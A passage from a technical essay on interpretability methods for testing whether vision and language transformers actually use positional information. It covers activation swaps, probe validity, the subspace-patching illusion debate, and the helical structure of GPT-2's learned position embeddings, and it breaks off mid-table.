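Mannes and colleagues tested whether a model uses the positions its features encode or only needs those features to be present. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and found about 20 features that respond to particular rows or columns of the image. They then replaced these features' values at the input to the third layer. With values from the same patch of a different image, which encode the right position, the supervised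 model's accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 81.2% when intact. With values from a different patch of the same image, which encode the wrong position, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Both swaps insert ordinary values of the same features, so the features' presence alone cannot explain the 24.8-point gap.

The supervised model also did worse with wrong positions than with none. Its accuracy was 61.5% with the position features set to zero. A second model, SAM, scored 65.2% with the features set to zero and 49.3% with them scrambled. Zeroing other, equally active features left the supervised model at 76.6%, so its accuracy depended more on the position features than their activity alone would suggest.

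This is strong evidence that content matters, though it falls a little short of the definition of use. In one image, the scrambled features changed the model's label from "coffee pot" to "water jug", but nobody had predicted that label. A complete test would compare each new label with the one the model gives when the patches are actually in the new arrangement.

### Which task, component, inputs and position?

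The claim that a model uses position is incomplete unless it names a behaviour. Harding defines use relative to a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. The objection has some force, because having to give a new explanation for every task limits how much each one explains. But a vision model could need layout to distinguish two kinds of jug and ignore it when recognising grass. Testing many tasks therefore seems a better way to reach a general claim than leaving the task out.

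A claim that a model uses position must also specify where in the model position is read. Editing an activation at the third layer tests the layers after it, but cannot show whether the first two use position. The edit also changes the input to everything downstream at once. To test a single attention head, researchers can use path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as sending the edited activation to one chosen component while the others receive the original.

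Results apply to the kind of inputs that produced them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a swap reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. They use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the correct answer changes from Mary to John, and from the second name to the first. A component that affects the result could therefore be responding to either the name or its position.

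An experimenter could change the position of "Mary" without changing the right answer by reversing the opening to "Mary and John" and keeping the second "John". But this changes the token index of "Mary", its order among the names and its distance from the end of the sentence all at once. Showing which of these the model uses requires inputs that vary one and keep the others constant.

### Two copies of the same signal

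The definition is hardest to apply when a network holds position in two places and either copy would be enough. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time suggests that the model uses neither. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that standard interventions on neural networks systematically miss such causes.

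Swaps can reveal more than removals, depending on how later layers combine the copies. Suppose copies A and B both encode position $i$, and the score changes in proportion to the position a later layer reads.

| How the later layer reads position | Remove A or B | Swap A to $j$ | Swap B to $j$ | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages whichever copies are present | no change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
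| Reads A, and B only if A is missing | no change | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the swaps detect both copies, but removal detects neither. In the second row, B has no effect while A is intact. The sensible conclusion is that the model does not use B on ordinary runs but would use it if A failed. Supporting this requires a further experiment that removes both copies and then restores B alone.

Backup components of this kind exist in real language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual head. Citing McGrath and colleagues, they report that this compensates for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible. Mannes and colleagues found a similar pattern in three rotary vision models, where later layers can partly rebuild lost positional information. Turning off one selected head's rotations in the last six layers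 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points in the intact models, but by a further 4.3 to 7.6 points when the rotations in the first six layers were already off.

Testing components jointly solves the problem in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A base-size vision transformer has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, for a total of 144 heads and 10,296 possible pairs. Two sources of position are also not always redundant. In the hybrid vision model, the added embedding did not make up for the loss of the rotations.

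### Effects that stop inside the network

Position can also change what happens inside a network without changing the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, an attention pattern may depend on position, and the output may depend on that pattern, yet changing the position may leave the output unchanged.

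Mannes and colleagues set the attention output of the third, fourth or fifth layer to zero in a vision model with rotary position embeddings. This weakened the correlation in later layers between patches' similarity and their closeness by 0.08 to 0.09, but changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a point. That attention output helps to build spatial structure, but labeling these images barely depends on it.

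The measure may be part of the answer. Accuracy changes only when the model's top label changes, so it can miss a small loss of confidence. If a continuous score also stays the same, then some internal component uses position but the behaviour does not. What to measure then depends on the purpose. Mueller notes that effects on the output may be enough for someone who wants to edit or prune a model, but someone who wants to know how it will generalise should include at least some internal effects.

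### Signals used only on rare inputs

A position signal can have a large effect on a few inputs but a small effect on average. If a position swap causes a full switch on 1% of inputs and nothing on the rest, the mean effect is 0.01, which is easy to mistake for noise. Even where position matters on average, its effect varies across inputs. In the test by Mannes and colleagues, the intact supervised model labelled 54 of the first 64 images correctly, and 35 of those 54 labels stayed the same when the position features were scrambled.

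A null result sets an upper limit on how often position matters. If a swap doesn't change the model's output on any of $n$ randomly chosen inputs, the true rate of change is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 inputs. This limit applies only to inputs of the same kind. A test set in which word order never affects the correct answer can't show whether the model would use word order on inputs where it does.

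### Training without position embeddings

Researchers sometimes train a network without position embeddings and treat its performance as evidence of how much an ordinary network relies on them. Training the original vision transformer without them lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this "a large gap", and it is large compared with the differences between the encodings they tried. Embeddings for separate rows and columns, relative encodings and embeddings added again at every layer all scored between 64.0% and 64.3%. The loss is modest, though, relative to the total accuracy.

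Removing the embeddings from a trained model has a far larger effect. Zeroing them cost the supervised model that Mannes and colleagues tested 56.3 points. The two experiments measured accuracy with different kinds of classifier, so the ratio between the losses means little. But the experiments also ask different questions. Let $\theta_p$ be the weights that training produces with position embeddings and $\theta_0$ the weights it produces without them, and let the second argument of $m$ show whether the embeddings are present during the test:

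$$\underbrace{m(\theta_p,p)-m(\theta_p,0)}_{\text{cost of removal}}=\underbrace{m(\theta_p,p)-m(\theta_0,0)}_{\text{cost of training without}}+\underbrace{m(\theta_0,0)-m(\theta_p,0)}_{\text{what retraining recovers}} .$$

Training without embeddings measures the middle difference. A network that never receives position can learn to rely on colour, texture and objects that fit inside one patch, which are evidently enough for most photographs. A network trained with position does not need to develop those alternatives as far, and it cannot develop them when an experimenter removes position, because its weights stay fixed. Canby and colleagues make a similar distinction between the properties a model already uses and those it could learn to use with further training.

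The drop in performance after removing the position embeddings comes closer to measuring how much the trained model uses them. But it shows only that the model needs them, and some of the drop may come from having no position vectors at all rather than from losing the information they carry. Permuting the embeddings, which keeps ordinary position vectors in place but scrambles their order, did almost as much damage to the same model, so supplying plausible vectors in the wrong order recovers little of the lost performance.

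If a trained model performs equally well after its position embeddings are zeroed, its weights can do the task without them. Any advantage from training with embeddings must then come from their help in finding good weights. But when a model trained without embeddings performs about as well as one trained with them, the second model may still rely on its embeddings. For example, the two language models that Haviv and colleagues trained performed almost equally well, but that result doesn't show how much the one with learned embeddings relied on them.

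## What a fair intervention on position requires

To test fairly whether a model uses position, an edit to an activation must be complete, selective and plausible. Suppose an experimenter edits the activation of a patch in the top row of an image so that it encodes the bottom row. The edit is complete if it removes the old position or fully replaces it with the new one. Otherwise, later layers receive a mixture of the two. It is selective if it leaves the patch's content unchanged. If it also alters information about the patch's colour, that change may explain any effect. It is plausible if the result resembles activations that occur in normal use. Otherwise, later layers may respond to it in ways they normally would not.

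### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues measure completeness and selectivity with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the edit. This separation matters because an edit designed to change one probe's answer will naturally look complete to that probe. A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property. Let $\hat P$ be its probabilities on the edited activation and $P^*$ the probabilities that a perfect edit would give. For a replacement, $P^*$ puts all the probability on the new value. For a removal, it spreads the probability evenly over all $k$ values. With $\delta$ as the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, completeness is

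$$c_{\text{replace}} = 1-\delta(\hat P,P^*), \qquad c_{\text{remove}} = 1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P,P^*).$$

The extra factor makes the removal score run from 0 to 1, because no distribution is further than $1-1/k$ from an even one.

Suppose an experimenter tries to remove position from a vision transformer with 196 patches, and the validation probe still gives the true position a probability of 0.5, with the rest spread evenly over the other positions. Completeness is then about 0.50. If the probe instead puts all its probability on one wrong position, completeness is 0, because the activation still clearly encodes a position. The probe's accuracy is also 0 in this case, so the removal would look perfect if accuracy were the only measure.

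Selectivity compares a validation probe's probabilities for some other property before and after the edit. In a position experiment, that property might be a word's part of speech or a patch's colour. Selectivity is $1-\delta/m$, where $\delta$ is the change in the probabilities and $m$ is the largest change possible from their original values. It covers only the properties that researchers probe. Hewitt and Liang use the same term for a different measure, based on random tags.

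Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. They tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose a singular or plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave that of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged. These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

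| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

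Making an edit stronger generally raised its completeness but lowered its selectivity. The nonlinear replacements were the most reliable edits in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb.

The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is the most informative, because both use the same trained classifiers. INLP projects out the directions that the classifiers use, while AlterRep pushes the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because no English sentence has a subject with no number, so there is no natural activation for removal to match. The low scores may also partly reflect the measure, since a probe that was never trained on number-free activations won't necessarily assign even probabilities to singular and plural.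 The experiments cover only one model and one task. But the argument applies well to position, because every token in a normal run has a position. Replacing a position is therefore usually a better test than removing it.

### Frozen and retrained probes

These validation probes are frozen, meaning they learn from ordinary activations and then classify edited ones without further training. A frozen probe can fail on edited activations even when they still contain the position information. Suppose an activation is $(5,1)$ at position A and $(3,-1)$ at position B. A probe adds the two numbers, subtracts 4, and answers A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. The results are 2 and −2, so it classifies both positions correctly.

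Setting the first number to zero changes the results to −3 and −5, so the probe predicts B every time, which is no better than guessing. A probe retrained on the edited activations is always right, because both numbers encoded position and the sign of the second is enough to identify it. The frozen probe failed because the edit shifted the activations, not because the information was lost. If the edit had set the first number to its mean, 4, the results would have been 1 and −1, and the frozen probe would still have been perfect.

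An experimenter who checks only the frozen probe might see it fail and report that position information has been removed, when it is still encoded in another direction. The information may also have just moved, as it does after an embedding permutation.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran both kinds of probe on a different property, the language of a maths problem. In each of four language models, they estimated ten directions that separate eleven languages and projected them out of the activations. At one middle layer per model, the accuracy of frozen probes fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, compared with about 9% for guessing. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every condition tested.

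A frozen probe's failure does not show that an edit targeted the right property. Punglia and colleagues projected out the ten directions along which activations vary most, which they found without using language labels, and this lowered the frozen probes' accuracy to between 19% and 36% in the same three models. Projecting out ten random directions left accuracy at 100%, so a comparison with random directions alone would make the language directions look special.

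A removal passes the stricter test if a retrained probe falls to chance. After a replacement, a frozen probe should predict the new position, and a retrained probe should be unable to recover the old one. The test with the retrained probe works only if the experimenter draws new positions at random for each input, because the probe could learn to undo a fixed rearrangement.

A retrained probe can decode position from information the model cannot use, because the model's later layers are not retrained after the edit. If an edit does not change the model's behaviour and a retrained probe still finds position, the experiment has not shown whether the model uses position.

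### The subspace-patching illusion

An edit can produce exactly the behaviour that an experimenter expects, but by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when an experimenter swaps a single direction of an activation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the earlier formula for a swap, here from a donor $a$ into a recipient $b$, becomes

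$$h_b' = h_b + (v\cdot h_a - v\cdot h_b)\,v .$$

The formula measures a difference along $v$ and then adds that amount along $v$. This causes a problem when $v$ combines two unrelated directions. One is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with position but nothing later in the network uses it. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but hardly varies in ordinary runs. The difference comes from the disconnected direction, but the swap adds it along the dormant direction too.

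Their toy network takes a position $x$ as input, computes three hidden numbers, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and returns $0h_1+2h_2+1h_3=x$. The first number, $h_1$, is disconnected from the output, $h_2$ is dormant because it is always 0, and $h_3$ carries the position to the output. In this example, the recipient is at position 1, with activation $(1,0,1)$, and the donor is at position 5, with activation $(5,0,5)$. The swap is along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which has no $h_3$ component.

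1. The donor and recipient measure $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$ along $v$. The difference, $4/\sqrt2$, comes entirely from $h_1$.
2. Adding $4/\sqrt2$ times $v$ means adding $(2,2,0)$, so the edited activation is $(3,2,1)$.
3. The output is $2\times2+1=5$, the donor's position.

This switches the output perfectly, but swapping $h_1$ alone leaves the output at 1, and so does swapping $h_2$ alone, because $h_2$ is zero in both activations. Swapping $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$, for which the output is also 5, so we can't tell from the output which direction carries position and which is misleading.

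Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer language model. The model completes sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, relying partly on a signal for which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent, to find directions along which swapping the activations' components makes the model favour the wrong name. They searched once in the hidden activations of the ninth layer's feed-forward network, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task, and once in the residual stream after that layer.

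The table shows what percentage of the score difference between the two names each swap removed, on average. At 100% the names tie on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher.

| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
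| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward network's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 input dimensions have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later layer, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the dimensions read by three attention heads that copy the correct name.

The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect when the ignored part was removed, and swapping the whole activation slightly favoured the right name. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in both tests. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a feed-forward direction with a stronger effect after replacing the network's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if the direction worked because of the trained weights.

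### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a property can also have an ignored part. They apply the same test to $h_3$ in the toy network. Removing the part that the output ignores changes its direction from $(0,0,1)$ to $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and by their calculation a swap from position 1 to 5 then gives only 1.8. This is a fifth of the original effect, so $h_3$ fails the test even though it genuinely carries position.

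That figure holds only if the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, makes the output 5, and $h_3$ passes. But the misleading direction also passes after the same treatment, because the network's single output depends on only one direction of the hidden activation. The toy network therefore supports Wu's criticism that this test can misclassify directions, though for a different reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix can use 768 dimensions.

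Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap with the 46.7% effect changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such an effect is still large for a single component, since three of that size would change the answer. A second criticism seems stronger, which is that in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it might not work for any other fact.

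The two groups disagree less about the measurements. In their own search, Wu and colleagues could switch about 70% of predictions from the residual stream and about 4% from the feed-forward network. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which every update to a token must pass through, and checking more than each direction's final effect. This seems like good advice for position experiments, whatever one calls the feed-forward result.

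### Measuring plausibility

Every ordinary activation in the toy network has the form $(x,0,x)$. The misleading swap produces $(3,2,1)$, and swapping the real carrier produces $(1,0,5)$. No input gives either of these, so an unusual activation is not always a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. It calls a departure harmless if, for example, it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally hidden. In the toy network, $(1,0,5)$ is harmless because only the ignored $h_1$ is out of place, while $(3,2,1)$ is pernicious because it switches on $h_2$.

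The toy activations vary along $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. A swap along that direction gives $(5,0,5)$, which is what the network produces at position 5. This is a good reason to estimate a position subspace from how activations vary with position, rather than search for the direction that changes the output most. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a more general warning from Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can align any network with any algorithm.

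One measure of plausibility is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D=\sqrt{(h'-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h'-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. It counts a departure as larger in directions where activations normally vary little. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score text, flags edited activations with $D>2$. It classes a flagged edit as pernicious if it changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, and otherwise as harmless.

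Neither threshold transfers easily to position experiments. If 768-dimensional activations follow a normal distribution, their typical distance from the mean is about $\sqrt{768}\approx 28$, so a cut-off of 2 would flag almost every unedited activation. It is better to set the cut-off from held-out ordinary activations. A large effect is also not evidence of a spurious pathway, because a successful edit of a position the model uses should have a large effect too.

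A position swap may also create a rare but legitimate combination, such as sky in the bottom row. Comparing the edited activations only with those from ordinary photographs would make the edit look worse than it is. It is fairer to compare them with activations from images whose patches the experimenter has moved.

Several methods are designed to keep edited activations realistic. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes causal scrubbing, which resamples activations to keep tests within the usual distribution, and optimal ablation, which chooses replacement values that minimise distortion. Another method trains a generative model on activations and uses it to move edited ones back towards the usual range.

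### Controls for a position experiment

Completeness, selectivity and plausibility scores describe the edited activation. Controls help show whether a change in behaviour comes from position, either by making a similar edit without changing position or by ruling out another possible explanation.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal rank | Removes as many random directions as the position subspace contains | Removing any set of directions that size would do as much harm |
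| Random features matched on activity | Zeroes other features that are active as often and as strongly | Silencing any equally active features would do as much harm |
| Same-position swap | Takes the position features from the same position in another input | Mixing parts of two activations does the harm |
| Other-image donor | Restores a component's output from a different image | Restored image content explains the recovery |
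| Reconstruction error added back | Adds whatever a sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct | The autoencoder's inaccuracy does the harm |

Random directions are often too easy a comparison because a position subspace may contain far more of an activation's squared length. On average, $r$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional space contain $r/d$ of that squared length, which is only 2.6% for 20 directions out of 768. High-variance directions, such as those Punglia and colleagues used, make a harder comparison, but they may themselves carry position, so equal harm from both edits would not show that position is unimportant. In a rotary model, the counterpart to removing random directions is turning off random planes of rotation. Mannes and colleagues turn off 16 of the 32 planes at random and compare the result with turning off the 16 for rows or the 16 for columns.

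Matching features on activity matters because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most tokens. In the models that Mannes and colleagues studied, the position features are active on 14–31% of tokens, while the median feature is active on less than 0.5%. Zeroing an arbitrary set of features would therefore change very little, so they drew five random sets with activity similar to that of the position features.

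A same-position swap is most useful when paired with a swap from a different position, as in the earlier test by Mannes and colleagues, because the difference between the two swaps' effects is better evidence than either effect alone.

An experiment that restores a signal in a run on shuffled patches needs to copy that signal from a different image, because an output copied from the same image's unshuffled run brings back image content as well as position. Mannes and colleagues controlled for this by copying the first feed-forward network's output from a different image, with positions matched. Classification accuracy fell to 0.6%, but the spatial structure returned just as before, so the original image's content could not explain it.

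Adding back the reconstruction error makes an edit more selective but less complete. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a reconstruction and an error, $h=\hat h+e$. Editing $\hat h$ and then adding $e$ ensures that nothing else changes, but $e$ may also contain position information. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed the position features and restored the error, retrained probes could still decode the exact position of 57–93% of patches.

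### Two opposite errors

An edit can greatly lower accuracy even if the model does not use position, because it may disturb content or push activations far from their normal range. Editing random directions or matched features gives an estimate of this damage, but the best protection is to predict the specific output that the new position should produce. Choosing donors that resemble the recipient also helps. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that swaps mix in interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the two activations.

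The opposite error is to treat a null result as evidence that the model does not use position. The edit may have left enough positional information for later layers to use. The model may also have used a second copy or rebuilt the information, as seen in rotary models. A null result is more convincing if retrained probes stay at chance in all the later layers and editing the suspected copies together still has no effect.

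The experimenter should also show that the chosen inputs can reveal an effect. In a model that adds position embeddings to token embeddings, a simple check is to permute the position embeddings before the first layer. If the model's behaviour does not change, a null result deeper in the network may only mean that the task does not require position.

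## The shape of learned position embeddings and whether models use it

GPT-2 small has a table of 1,024 learned position embeddings, one for each position in its longest input, and each is a vector of 768 numbers. After training, these vectors lie along a smooth curve, although almost any arrangement of distinct vectors would be enough to tell positions apart. About 90% of the variation among the vectors lies along three directions, and plotted along those directions they form a helix, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Only a few positions, including the first and the last, lie away from the curve.

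Training produced this order, so some layer probably used these directions at some point. The trained model might use the curve to find the previous token or to estimate how far into a text a token is. Testing these two possibilities requires different experiments.

### Order, length and angle

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, measured how orderly the embedding table is by fitting a linear regression from each embedding to its position number. They used the first 512 positions and tested the regression on positions left out of the fit. The regression could not predict these positions if the vectors were unrelated, so this tests structure better than a classifier that has seen every position. The average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 34.14 for BERT, and 6.06 for RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture. Always guessing the middle position would give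 an average error of 128.

Wang and Chen attribute the difference to the training task. BERT fills in missing words using text on both sides, which may only require knowing which words are nearby. GPT-2 predicts the next word from earlier ones only. They also initialized the position embeddings of a new one-layer text classifier with each table. Average accuracy over six tasks was 79.7% with GPT-2's table, 78.7% with BERT's and 78.0% with random vectors. The order in GPT-2's table therefore helps a new network somewhat, but this experiment doesn't show how GPT-2 itself uses it.

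In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of the position embeddings in three sizes of GPT-2 vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. The position embeddings are also nearly orthogonal to the token embeddings, which represent the words. The largest cosine between a position embedding and a token embedding is 0.15.

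Gibson points out that these two properties together limit how much position leaks into content when the model normalises its activations, as the equal-length codes did in the toy case with four positions. A cosine of 0.15 weakens this limit only slightly, because it changes the length of the sum by about 7% when the token and position embeddings are equally long. Limiting the leak is a plausible reason for training to favour such a table, although measuring the table can't show that uneven lengths would have made the model worse.

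### Other models have other curves

Learned position embeddings do not form a helix in every model. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared learned tables from several model families by plotting the cosine similarity of two embeddings against the distance between their positions. A helix with several turns produces regular waves in this plot because the curve repeatedly returns to the same side.

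| Model | Training text | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | web pages | regular waves |
| Galactica, 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters | academic papers | waves |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | academic papers | closer to a steady decline |
| OPT, 350 million | general text | waves much like GPT-2's |
| OPT, 125 million and 1.3 billion or more | general text | no regular waves |
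| CodeParrot, 110 million | Python code | waves that differ from GPT-2's |
| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | Python code | different again |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest OPT model lacks the waves and the next largest has them. The architecture doesn't determine it either. Luo and Love found that in copies of GPT-2 small trained on neuroscience articles, similarity declined weakly out to about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and then rose back to zero. They report the same shape for copies trained on reversed text and on permuted text. Neighbouring tokens in permuted text usually weren't neighbours in the original, so a decline with distance doesn't by itself show that a position embedding table reflects which words belong together.

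Luo and Love leave open whether the waves help a model or are an accident of training, but the larger OPT models show that a language model can work without them.

In vision transformers, the corresponding pattern is two-dimensional. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches had similar learned embeddings if they were close together in the image or in the same row or column. The network received the patches as a plain sequence, so it must have learned the grid during training. This may be why embeddings built from separate rows and columns gave no improvement. Permuting the embeddings would test whether the trained classifier relies on this arrangement.

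### The position curve in deeper layers

The embedding table describes only the input to the first layer. To find the part of later activations that depends on position, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, run many texts through a model and average. For the activation at position $t$ in text $c$, they write

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

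Here $\mu$ is the mean of all activations at that layer. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average activation over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains.

Suppose each activation were a single number, and the first two positions had activations of 5 and 7 in one text and 1 and 5 in another. The overall mean is 4.5. The averages at the two positions are 3 and 6, so the position parts are −1.5 and 1.5. The averages of the two texts are 6 and 3, so the context parts are 1.5 and −1.5. For the first token of the first text, the mean, position part and context part add up to $4.5-1.5+1.5=4.5$. The actual activation is 5, so the residual is 0.5. In a real model, the context part mostly reflects a text's topic, and the individual word's identity falls largely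 into the residual.

Song and Zhong applied this to every layer of several language models. In each model, the position parts form a smooth, often spiral curve that needs only about 8 to 13 dimensions, and sometimes fewer in the last few layers. The curve is also large in GPT-2, where it scores 0.84 on web text by a measure that compares the strongest direction of the position parts with that of all the activations.

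The same measure gives 0.30 for BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and 0.14 for Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings. Neither model adds a position vector to its input, so their smaller curves must come from attention and the causal mask.

The curves in GPT-2's later layers are not just the original embeddings carried along by the residual stream. Song and Zhong report that the average length of an activation grows more than a hundredfold through the network, and that activations before and after the first layer are nearly orthogonal. The curves also don't depend on which tokens usually appear at each position, since GPT-2 has almost the same low-dimensional structure on computer code as on web text, and BLOOM keeps its curve on random tokens.

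In a small model trained only on addition problems, the position parts jumped abruptly between positions instead of changing smoothly, which suggests that the smoothness comes from training on language. The model answered more than 99% of ordinary test problems correctly but fewer than 20% of those with shorter numbers. Song and Zhong suspect that the jumps caused these failures, though one model with both traits isn't enough evidence to establish that.

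The decomposition can split attention scores into position and content terms in any layer, much as Ke and colleagues did in the first layer. In one GPT-2 head that attends to neighbouring tokens, the position–position term accounts for most of the pattern. In heads that detect repeated words, the content terms dominate. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term is highest at the token's own position for at least 80% of positions. Because the curve is smooth, the score is also high just before that position, so the head attends locally.

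This is closer to evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because the scores determine where a head attends. But it doesn't show how the model's predictions would change if the position part changed.

### What a helix makes possible

A helix would be a convenient shape for a model that receives absolute positions but needs relative ones. Take a toy helix of radius $r$ that turns by an angle $\omega$ and rises by $a$ at each position:

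$$p(t) = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; at).$$

Moving $k$ places along it is the same operation everywhere:

$$p(t+k) = R_k\,p(t) + (0,0,ak),$$

where $R_k$ is a rotation about the axis by $k\omega$. As with sinusoidal embeddings, a single attention matrix can therefore target a fixed offset. If the matrix turns the query's position vector back by $k\omega$ and ignores the axis, the position–position score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

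$$S\cos\big(\omega(i-k-j)\big),$$

where $S$ combines the radius with the strength of the matrix. The score is highest at $j=i-k$.

The shift along the axis is less useful for this purpose. For a fixed query, the axis contributes a linear function of $j$ to the score, so its contribution must be highest at one end of the sequence and can't peak in the middle. If the embeddings lay on a straight line, no fixed matrix could single out "three tokens back" from them. A long line would also tend to need vectors of very unequal lengths, whereas a curve can keep many points apart while staying close to the origin.

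### Why a slow curve cannot find the previous token

The rotation is exact, but for nearby tokens the differences in score are tiny. Let the helix make one turn over 1,024 positions, so that neighbours are $360/1024\approx 0.35$ degrees apart. A head that looks for the previous token gives it a score of $S$, and gives the tokens on either side $S\cos\omega$. The gap is

$$S(1-\cos\omega)\approx 0.000019\,S.$$

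For the previous token to get about 20 times the attention of the token before it, the gap between their scores has to be 3, because $e^3\approx 20$. That requires $S\approx 160{,}000$, and the head would then put 91% of its attention on the previous token. With $S=100$, attention follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 tokens, cut off by the causal mask, and the previous token gets about 5%.

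More turns would help, because the gap grows with the square of the number of turns. With ten turns, $S$ would need to be only about 1,600. But then tokens about 102 positions apart would point in the same direction around the circle, and the head would attend to all of them.

A slow curve alone can therefore direct a head to roughly the right position, but not specifically to the immediately preceding token. In GPT-2's real table, the 10% or so of variation outside the three directions includes faster waves, which could in principle separate neighbours. Finding out whether GPT-2 needs such fine detail from its table requires an intervention.

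### Blurring the embedding table

The intervention averages the rows of GPT-2 small's position embedding table in groups of consecutive positions. With groups of five, the five positions in each group share one vector, so nothing in the input distinguishes them.

Averaging GPT-2's position embeddings within groups of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring positions barely changes the model's output, and performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. One test prompt contains several requests to copy a string exactly, with correct replies, and ends with the string "apple orange" and the beginning of a reply. GPT-2 assigns more than 99% probability to "apple" or a variant of it, and if the string is "orange apple", it assigns more than 99% to "orange". Both results hold after the averaging, even though two neighbouring words will then usually have the same position embedding.

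Previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, are also nearly unaffected. The main ones in GPT-2 small are L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 (L4H11 is head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero).

GPT-2 may still use the helix. Averaging in groups of ten moves no position by more than 4.5 places, or 1.6 degrees on the toy helix, so information about rough position survives. The experiment tests whether the model needs a separate vector for each position, and on these prompts it evidently does not. This evidence comes from a few prompts and attention plots, not from average loss over a large body of text, so a small increase in loss could have gone unnoticed.

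The causal mask can explain how the order of tokens within a group survives. Suppose each row of the table were just its position number, starting from 1. Averaging the rows in groups of five gives tokens 1 to 5 the value 3 and tokens 6 to 10 the value 8. A head that attends equally to every token so far outputs the running mean of these values.

| Token | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
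| Blurred value | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
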